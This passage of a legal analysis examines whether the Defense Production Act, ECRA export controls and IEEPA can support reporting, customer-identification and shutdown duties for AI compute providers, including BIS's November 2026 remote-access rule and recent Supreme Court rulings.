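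The bill would make modest changes to section 705 but keep the central power to require reports. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for anyone who refuses to provide information and for officials who disclose confidential answers. It would also bar the president from using the information he collects to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning details whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment or unfairness. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these changes would authorize regular reports on AI safety or require a company to build anything.

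The privacy restriction could limit customer identification. It probably would not affect a provider's list of corporate customers, but the passport numbers and payment details of individual customers might well count as sensitive. The government could then find it harder to use an industrial survey to check who rents computing power.

Elsewhere, the bill would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which might strengthen the case for safety reports. Officials could then tie questions about whether a model could help someone create a pathogen directly to a stated purpose of the DPA. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, whose work could give the government another reason to request information.

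The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) might narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as potentially limiting priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. However, in the bill as introduced, this condition appears in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. A court could therefore conclude that it does not apply to an ordinary priority contract, such as an order for computing time. The condition would plainly apply to a plan to allocate AI chips across the market. The bill would also limit such a plan to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that defense needs required it, so a permanent system of meters and cut-off switches could hardly depend on the allocation power.

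### The test duties under the DPA

The DPA gives limited support for identifying customers. BIS could ask a provider to name its largest AI customers, American or foreign, as part of an industrial survey. Requiring the provider to verify every applicant before opening an account would go beyond collecting information, because it would regulate how the provider does business. Neither Biden's order nor the 2024 proposal included such checks under the DPA.

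The DPA offers much better support for requiring reports of large training runs. Unlike IEEPA, it can reach American developers and companies that train models in their own data centers. Biden required the developer to report the run, but section 705 applies to any person, so BIS could also ask the cloud provider and compare the answers. BIS could not assume, though, that every provider had a reliable way to detect these runs.

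The DPA does not give the government a general power to stop a customer's workload. A priority order might displace a workload if the government needed the machines, but a finding that the model was dangerous would not be enough. Section 705 does not supply this power because it concerns information, and it is doubtful that Title I authorizes the government to make a provider install a shutdown mechanism it lacks.

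The DPA is a less secure basis for lasting duties than its long history suggests. The president can continue Obama's cyber emergency with a yearly notice, but Congress must vote to renew the DPA, which has had four different expiry dates since September 2025. A one-time survey can be completed between those dates, but a provider asked to spend several years building a reporting system would have reason to wait to see whether Congress renewed the act.

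## Export controls on renting advanced chips remotely

Unlike the DPA, ECRA has no general expiry date, so BIS's export rules under it do not depend on Congress renewing the act. In November 2026 BIS used ECRA to restrict data centers outside the United States from renting large numbers of advanced chips to companies from China and some other countries. That rule is in force, unlike the ones Commerce proposed under IEEPA and the DPA. But ECRA covers the movement and use of goods, software and technology, and renting a chip remotely does not move it.

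### What ECRA controls

Section 1753 of ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country. These controls apply to an item wherever it goes, so they bind foreign owners and sellers as well as American ones.

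ECRA also gives the government a narrower power over the activities of US persons, wherever they are, even if they ship nothing. Congress limited it to activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could use this power against an American cloud company that rented chips to a foreign intelligence service, but the list doesn't include training a commercial AI model.

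Renting computing power does not fit easily into either category, because the customer sends data and gets results but never receives the chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships no item to the user. BIS first took this position in 2009, when cloud computing was a small industry.

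The advice became more important once BIS began restricting AI chips. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to export them "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement applies even when such a company operates elsewhere. But the 2023 rule did not specify whether a Malaysian data center that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company had bought them "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as builders put up data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

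### Duties attached to a data-center license

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went by requiring a license to export them to any country, with an exception for 18 allies. Under this AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could expect to be refused licenses for embargoed countries. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the default allocation for each remaining country at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could have received about 50,000 of them.

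A data center operator could avoid applying for a license for each shipment by becoming a validated end user. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two versions of this status:

- A universal authorization would have let a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries build data centers in most of the world. The company would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in those countries, and could have put no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere.
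- A national authorization would have covered specified locations, up to a specified scale.

Both versions required reports to BIS, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that they also set conditions on security and access. The security condition was in effect a capability duty. Section 1754 of ECRA lets Commerce attach conditions to export licenses, so BIS can require equipment and procedures that the act does not mention. But a company that installs chips in Virginia needs no export license, so these conditions would not bind it.

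Another part of the Diffusion Rule did affect data centers in the United States, by controlling exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. If a foreign customer had trained such a model in Virginia and downloaded it abroad, the download would have been an export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that in some such cases the cloud provider risked aiding and abetting a violation and should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The rule would therefore have given providers a reason to look for large training runs by foreign customers on their American machines, without requiring a declared emergency.

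BIS never enforced the rule. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) gives May 15, 2025, as the compliance date for most of it, and January 15, 2026, for the data-center security requirements. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. At the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. Exporters must investigate such warning signs, but the statement did not prohibit the rentals.

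In January 2026, under the Trump administration, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also made customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access a condition of licenses for certain chip exports to China.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS posted the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before BIS considered public comments. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

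The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to supply advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centers abroad. A supplier needs the license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS decides applications case by case.

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would exceed the threshold, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Clusters of this size are far below the scale of frontier training. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered a report under President Biden's order. That order's cluster threshold was about 130 times as high as the new rule's. The new rule also covers any use of the chips except running systems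 that only recommend products or content.

Only the capacity available to restricted companies counts toward the threshold. An operator with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and remain under it. Law firms describe the count differently when there are several such customers. WilmerHale adds up the access of all restricted companies, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests that each group is counted separately.

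An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as one unit, even if the link is only digital. A restricted company also can't avoid the rule by going through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data center's customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, the customer's computing counts as access "for" the Chinese company.

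BIS treats a change from a permitted use of chips to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which requires a license even if the chips don't move. For example, an operator in Frankfurt that bought 2,000 H100s for German customers would need a license before renting 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. This applies even if the operator took no part in the original shipment, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centers run by American companies. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use may require one.

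To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers. These checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A foreign data center that wants more American chips therefore has to screen all its customers, and its suppliers do much of the enforcement.

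To continue, a data center that already provides "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date. The rule does not define "significant", although BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

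The rule separately requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. For the other five countries, a supplier doesn't need this license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but it must report each month's transactions to BIS. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. Because the reports cover only hardware shipments, they would not show BIS which customers later rented the chips or what those customers trained.

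### Does renting fall within ECRA?

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing shipment limits by using data centers in third countries. The rule's text calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

BIS went further and claimed that its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" had always applied when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It told companies that had violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim, since Chinese companies had rented chips abroad for years, apparently believing it was legal.

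WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule. BIS had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under ECRA, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

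The request to Congress for explicit authority is limited evidence that BIS lacks the power already, because an agency may ask for such authority to avoid a lawsuit even if it believes it has it. The government argued similarly in the Brooklyn iPhone case that Congress's failure to extend CALEA proved little. BIS's old advice on cloud computing is stronger evidence against existing authority, because in it BIS interpreted its own regulations, and companies built their businesses around that interpretation.

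The best reply relies on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, which covers a change in an item's "end-use" as well as its "end user", so a transfer can occur without the chip moving. Section 1754 also directs Commerce to list end uses that threaten national security and to restrict the supply of controlled items for them. BIS can reconcile this with its earlier advice because that advice concerned whether the provider was sending anything to the customer, while the new rule concerns how the provider uses a chip it received subject to American controls. A German operator that switches its chips from local customers to a Chinese AI company has arguably changed the chips' end use, even though the Chinese company receives no chip.

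Opponents can point to ECRA's separate list of activities by US persons. When Congress wanted BIS to control services as well as items, it named the subjects, and commercial computing was not among them. Opponents can also argue that if every new rental counted as a change of use, BIS could regulate almost any service that a foreign company provides with an American machine. In their view, a data center's end use is renting out computing power, which stays the same when one customer replaces another.

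These arguments support some parts of the rule better than others. BIS has strong authority to require a license for a new shipment, because export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. The customer checks are also well supported, since section 1754 lets Commerce require compliance measures and the information it needs to carry out the act. Requiring a license for a later change of customer is more debatable, but it has a plausible basis in the definition of a transfer.

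The 90-day requirement is the hardest to justify. A data center that installed its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since may have exported nothing and changed nothing since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that would make such a license necessary. BIS's reading of the 2023 control could supply that prohibition if the Chinese company uses more than half of the data center's computing power, but not if it rents, for example, 1,000 of 20,000 chips.

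BIS may get operators to comply without winning that argument, because an operator that ignores the 90-day deadline risks losing access to future chips, and few data centers can compete for long without them. BIS has also said it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements.

### Limits on court review

ECRA makes these questions unusually hard to bring to court. Companies normally challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires most agencies to invite comments before making a rule and lets courts set a rule aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS's export control work from both the rulemaking procedures and that form of court review. BIS cites the section in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*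 (2026) as its reason for issuing a final rule without advance notice or comment.

Because of the exemption, the remote-access rule could take effect three days after BIS posted it. A cloud company also cannot rely on the usual claim that BIS failed to explain why it abandoned its earlier advice. The FCC did not have this exemption when the universities challenged its broadband order in 2005.

A company can still argue that a rule violates the Constitution or that BIS acted entirely outside its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second kind of claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had placed a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need special licenses, over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list it for human rights abuses. The court refused to suspend the listing while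 the case continued. It required the company to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition.

That test is much harder to meet than the ordinary one. If BIS's authority over rented chips is merely unclear, as WilmerHale says, a challenger would probably lose even if its reading of ECRA were the better one. A challenge to the 90-day requirement would have the best chance, but the challenger would still need to show that BIS had violated a clear prohibition.

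A company could also ignore the rule and raise the argument as a defense if the government prosecuted it. A judge would have to decide whether the rule was within the statute before anyone could go to prison for breaking it. Few executives would take that risk, because ECRA's criminal penalties are as heavy as IEEPA's. A disputed reading of ECRA could therefore shape the market for years without a court deciding whether it was correct.

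### Data centers abroad and customers at home

The rule applies to data centers outside the United States. National Law Review points out that ECRA's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and that a chip installed in an American data center has not been exported. Each example below involves 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold.

| Customer | Location of the chips | Does section 744.24 require a license? |
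|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | Germany | Yes |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Germany | Yes |
| American company training a model for a Chinese company | Germany | Yes |
| American company training a model for its own use | Germany | No |
| Chinese company | Virginia | No |
| American company | Virginia | No |

A Chinese company that loses access to advanced chips in Germany could try to rent the same chips in Virginia, which is an odd result for a rule about Chinese access to American computing. IEEPA gives the government power to regulate that rental, but the Commerce Department has not finished the rule that would require cloud providers to identify their customers.

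The rule comes closer to imposing customer identification than either of the other two test duties. Data center operators abroad must investigate who owns and controls their customers if they want to keep buying American chips. They must investigate American customers too, because an American company may be training models for a Chinese one. Under ECRA, providers in the United States have no such duty for customers of their domestic data centers.

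The rule measures how many chips restricted companies can use, which an operator can work out from its contracts. It does not require anyone to report a training run, so operators don't have to count operations or distinguish training from other work, which is difficult. Finding out whether a customer is training a model for someone else is harder. Katten recommends that operators get statements from customers about what they will use the chips for. BIS could also bring back a control on exporting model weights, which would give it a reason to ask about foreign customers' training runs in the United States, but not about a model that an American company trained and kept there.

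BIS can also refuse a license to an operator abroad that serves a restricted company, which would force the operator to end the company's access or reduce it below the threshold. But the rule does not require operators to be able to cut off a particular training run. Katten suggests that operators write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, though the law does not require this. BIS could make meters and cut-off controls a condition of each license, much as the Diffusion Rule did with security. This would be the most direct way to create a capability duty under ECRA, but it would apply only to operators that need a license and would not let BIS stop an American customer's workload in Virginia.

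ECRA is permanent, which makes it a much more durable basis for such duties than the statute it replaced, the Export Administration Act of 1979. That act expired in 1994, and presidents kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA for most of the next 24 years, until Congress passed ECRA.

BIS's rules under ECRA are less stable than the statute itself, because the agency can withdraw them as quickly as it issues them. In September 2025 it extended its controls on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule for a year in November, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. An operator deciding whether to build expensive compliance controls for the remote-access rule can be fairly sure that ECRA will still exist in five years, but much less sure about the rule.

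## How courts would test a broad reading of these powers

Courts have had few chances to rule on duties for compute providers, because Commerce never finished its rules under IEEPA and the DPA, and BIS's remote-access rule took effect only in November 2026. But the Supreme Court has recently decided two cases about how judges should read broad grants of power. In 2024 it ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and in 2026 it interpreted IEEPA.

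### The tariff case

In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports, 10 percent on most Chinese imports, and at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Two small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington, D.C. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes over tariffs.

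IEEPA does not mention tariffs. To justify the tariffs, the government relied on two words in the statute's list of powers, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that those words do not let a president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only parts of it had a majority.

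| Part | Subject | Justices in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| I | The facts and the lower courts' rulings | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| II-A-1 | Congress's constitutional power to tax | The same six |
| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| II-B | The meaning of "regulate ... importation" | The same six as in Part I |
| III | Conclusion that the president needed clear authorization | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |

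Lower courts must follow the parts of the Supreme Court's tariff opinion that six justices joined. The rest is not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

The six justices reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Each of the nine verbs in IEEPA's list, which include "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", lets a president sanction foreigners or control Americans who do business with them, but none plainly lets him raise money. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress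 to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

The government argued that a tariff is milder than a ban on imports, which IEEPA plainly allows. The majority replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the listed powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

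Kavanaugh also relied on history. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff, and an appeals court upheld it under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. In 1976, a year before Congress passed IEEPA, the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh argued that Congress must have known the words could authorize tariffs. The majority answered that a single appeals court ruling had not settled their meaning and that the oil statute was more broadly worded. The majority also had good evidence from other tariff laws, which mention duties explicitly and usually limit their size, duration or the procedure for imposing them.

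The majority declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, so the ruling leaves open most of what a president might want to do to cloud companies under IEEPA.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress before accepting an executive claim to a power of vast economic and political significance. They are especially wary when an agency claims to find a major new power in an old statute. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion in student debt under a power to "waive or modify" the terms of student aid.

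Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would have applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs as well. They rejected the government's argument that emergency laws deserve a broader reading, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. They also refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. She combined IEEPA's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of transaction they govern and counted 99 possible powers. Apart from the one in dispute, none involved raising revenue. Kavanaugh accepted the doctrine in general, but argued that the Court had never applied it to foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion.

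The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), expects challengers to use the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions. The firm calls the refusal to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine a "holding", but only three justices joined that passage. If the justices keep to their positions, at most three would apply the doctrine to a rule about foreign affairs, because Kagan's side does not use it and Kavanaugh's side would not use it there. Six accept it for domestic rules. The doctrine therefore threatens duties on American companies under the DPA more than duties concerning foreign customers under IEEPA or ECRA.

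### Loper Bright and the broadband decision

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for fishing businesses that objected to a federal agency's requirement that they pay for observers on their boats. The Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law".

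In the Supreme Court's view, even an unclear statute has a best reading, and judges must find it rather than accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. Judges may still find the agency's view persuasive, especially when it depends on facts the agency knows well. If Congress expressly gives an agency discretion, the court must decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed within them.

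The American Constitution Society, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, objected that the ruling invites judges to second-guess experts, but it also noted that the decision "does not call into question prior cases that relied on the Chevron framework". A holding that upheld a particular agency action under *Chevron* remains precedent, and a later court needs a better reason to overturn it than that it relied on *Chevron*.

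The 2006 decision that upheld the FCC's broadband order therefore still stands. But it came from the federal appeals court in Washington, so it does not bind other appeals courts or the Supreme Court. In 2025 the Supreme Court also held that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case need not accept the FCC's interpretation of a statute. A broadband company facing a CALEA suit elsewhere could therefore argue again that the statute does not cover it.

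The FCC could not rely on *Chevron* in a new attempt to cover cloud computing. But Sentelle also relied on CALEA's substantial replacement clause, which expressly delegates authority to the FCC. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to make such delegations, so a court would still respect a finding under that clause, after first deciding for itself what "switching" and "replacement" mean.

The exclusion for information services contains no similar delegation, so the FCC would have to show that its reading is best. Judge Edwards, dissenting from Sentelle's opinion, accused the FCC of seeking "administrative amendment of the statute". A court would now weigh his reading and the FCC's equally. The FCC's argument for treating rented processors as a telephone service was already weak, and it would probably fail without deference.

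### Identity checks under IEEPA

A challenger to the customer-identification rule could argue that no president before 2021 had used IEEPA to make cloud companies check their customers' identities. In support, the challenger could cite the six-justice part of *Learning Resources*, which treated the lack of earlier tariffs under IEEPA as strong evidence that the power to impose them did not exist. The challenger could add that the rule would require millions of Americans to show that they were not foreign, and that Commerce was relying on an emergency more than a decade old.

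The government's best answer is that identity checks closely resemble the powers on IEEPA's list. The majority described those powers as including "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes a rule for American companies that rent computers to foreigners. It also quoted a dictionary that defines "regulate" as to control or to "direct by rule or restriction". Kagan gave quotas and quarantines as examples of measures that fit the list. IEEPA's separate provision on records and reports strengthens the argument.

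The rule is also small by the standards of major questions cases. Commerce's highest estimate of its cost was $171.7 million a year. The smallest program for which Roberts gave a total in his comparison, a pandemic ban on evictions, involved nearly $50 billion.

Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether a rented server counts as property in which a foreign national has an interest. But IEEPA lets the president issue regulations "prescribing definitions", so the government could argue that Congress expressly gave him some discretion over what the statute's terms mean. The government would probably win on identity checks even without that argument.

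A ban on a foreign customer's account fits the verb "prohibit" even better, but it could conflict with IEEPA's exceptions. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce's restrictions on the video app TikTok, which would have barred American companies from hosting it. They found the restrictions probably violated the exception for informational materials. A company that rents chips to train a model has a weaker claim to that exception than an app whose users exchange videos, but courts might not treat every hosting ban as an ordinary sanction.

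*Learning Resources* would apply most directly to a fee. If Commerce charged providers a fee for every chip-hour they rented to foreigners, and used the money to fund oversight, challengers could argue that the fee is a tax that IEEPA does not authorize.

### Conditions on foreign rentals and duties on every provider

If Commerce licensed large foreign rentals only to providers that could meter and stop the customer's work, a provider could avoid the duty by declining those rentals. Commerce would be setting terms for a transaction it could probably ban outright.

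After *Learning Resources*, the government cannot assume that a power to ban includes every milder power. It would need to show that a condition it places on cloud providers is the same kind of measure as those the statute lists. It has a good argument for requiring a meter or cut-off on a foreign customer's account, because that restricts a foreign transaction and raises no revenue. However, no court has approved such a condition for cloud computing.

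If Commerce instead ordered every large American data center to install the same controls for all its customers, the order would cover many American customers outside IEEPA's reach. It would be closer to a general domestic regulation than to a sanction.

The government's best answer would be that foreign and American customers share the same machines, so the controls must cover both groups. This argument is weaker than the similar one for checking every customer's identity, because a provider that knows which customers are foreign can run their work on separate machines and install the controls only there. A court would probably accept a duty covering all customers only if the provider could not separate them this way.

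### Reports under the DPA

The DPA applies to American companies, so six justices might consider the major questions doctrine relevant. Soon after President Biden signed his order, the law firm Morrison Foerster asked in *The AI Executive Order* whether the act's definition of "national defense" covered the reports.

The definition includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, meaning measures to prepare for or reduce a hazard's effects on civilians. The government could argue that it needs safety reports to prepare for an attack carried out with a model's help. A challenger could reply that the definition covers only preparedness programs carried out under the Stafford Act, and that a report to BIS is not part of one.

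A challenger would also argue under the major questions doctrine that a power to collect information does not clearly authorize permanent safety supervision. The government's best answer is that a reporting requirement leaves the company free to train and sell its model. The government could also cite a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a vaccine mandate for healthcare workers. The statute in that case did not mention vaccines, but officials had regularly set safety conditions for the facilities where those workers were employed.

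That comparison works well for reports on computing clusters, which are close to what BIS already collects. It is weaker for quarterly reports on whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon or can escape human control, because BIS has no comparable history of supervising product safety. Courts applying the doctrine also consider political importance, and oversight of advanced AI is a major political issue even if the reports cost little to produce.

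If a court applied the doctrine, it would probably uphold the cluster reports and reject permanent safety reporting. Without the doctrine, safety reporting would be a closer question, since section 705 gives the president broad discretion to decide what information he needs. But under *Loper Bright* the court would not have to accept BIS's view that a safety test is a fact about the defense industry. It would give more weight to BIS's evidence of how military contractors use the models. A duty to install a cut-off switch would probably fail with or without the doctrine.

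### Remote access under ECRA

Challengers to BIS's rule on remote access have good evidence for a major questions argument, because BIS reversed its earlier advice and had asked Congress for explicit authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to pass similar programs against an agency that had tried to create one by rule. The evidence of congressional refusal is weaker here, because the House passed the remote-access bill.

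The government's best answer to the doctrine is that export controls concern foreign affairs, where six justices would probably not apply it. Gorsuch would make an exception for foreign affairs only where the president also has some constitutional power of his own. That exception might not win BIS his vote, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

*Loper Bright* would also help challengers less than under the other statutes, because the decision relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and ECRA exempts BIS from that act's provisions on court review. In the few challenges still available, a court would not simply choose the better reading of "in-country transfer". A judge in a criminal case, however, would owe BIS's reading no deference.

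### Constitutional limits on a new statute

Congress could answer most of these objections by writing the duty into a statute, as it did in CALEA. The statute would still have to comply with the First and Fourth Amendments.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a business's services, if they serve a legitimate interest and are not unduly burdensome. In 2018 it refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that required some pregnancy clinics to post notices about state services, including abortion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it thought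 the law compelled the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

Courts would probably uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as a customer's name, a data center's location and the size of a training run. A duty to assess how dangerous a customer's model might become would be easier to challenge, because the provider would have to state a judgment it might disagree with. Congress could reduce the legal risk by keeping the reports confidential. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a duty to report investment holdings, partly because only the regulator would see the information.

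A provider could also argue that requiring it to write software for a cut-off switch is compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 against an order to write code, but the government withdrew its request before a court decided the point. The argument would be hard to win against a statute that required a working control and left its design to the provider, because such a law would regulate what the machine can do, and CALEA has for three decades required carriers to modify their equipment.

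The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and means of payment. Hotels had to keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

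The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. It held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being penalized for refusing it. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. The Court added that the police could use an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without showing probable cause, as long as the hotel could contest it. Officers could also guard the records while the review was pending if they suspected someone would tamper with them.

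The Supreme Court allows more intrusive inspections of "closely regulated" industries. It had recognized only four (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) when Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that hotels belonged on the list because governments had regulated them for centuries. Cloud providers have no such history, so although a new statute could require them to keep customer records, it should let them contest a demand for them before any penalty applies.

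Routine reporting requirements raise fewer legal problems. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements that banks keep records and report large cash transactions. A duty to report chip-hours would be similar, because the provider already measures them for billing.

A duty to search customers' code and data for signs of a dangerous model would be much riskier. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests that federal rules required private railroads to conduct. Customers could make the same argument about a search that the government ordered a cloud company to perform. A cut-off based only on chip use would largely avoid the problem.

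### Who could sue, and when

A provider that must spend money to comply has the clearest right to sue. It usually does not have to break the rule first, but it must generally wait for the agency's final decision. Providers could not have obtained a ruling on the 2024 proposals under IEEPA and the DPA, because neither proposal imposed a duty.

Customers who challenged the rule would have to show that it harmed them. A foreign company that lost its account could do so easily. In the 1974 banking case, the Court refused to consider depositors' objections to the reporting of domestic cash transactions because they had not claimed to have made any transactions large enough to be reported. An American who rents one small server would face the same obstacle in challenging a duty to report huge training runs.

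The court and the deadline for a challenge depend on the statute. A challenger has 60 days to ask an appeals court to review an FCC order. For most other agency rules, including Commerce's rules under IEEPA and the DPA, a challenger normally goes to a district court and has six years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, those six years start when the rule first injures the challenger, so a company founded in 2035 could sue over a rule from 2027. This makes rules less durable, because even after the government wins in court, a new company can raise the same objection in another part of the country.

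A court can dismiss a suit because it was filed in the wrong court. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of two small businesses' suit because they had filed it in the district court, even though it adopted their view of IEEPA in the companion case.

The tariffs stayed in force for about a year while the cases continued, because the lower courts had suspended their own rulings. Arnold & Porter put the amount collected at an estimated $170 billion and said the Court had not decided how to handle refunds. A compute provider would have less to recover, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow money damages. If it spent $50 million on meters before a court struck down the rule, it would probably have to bear the cost itself.

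## California's SB 1047 and its duties for computing clusters

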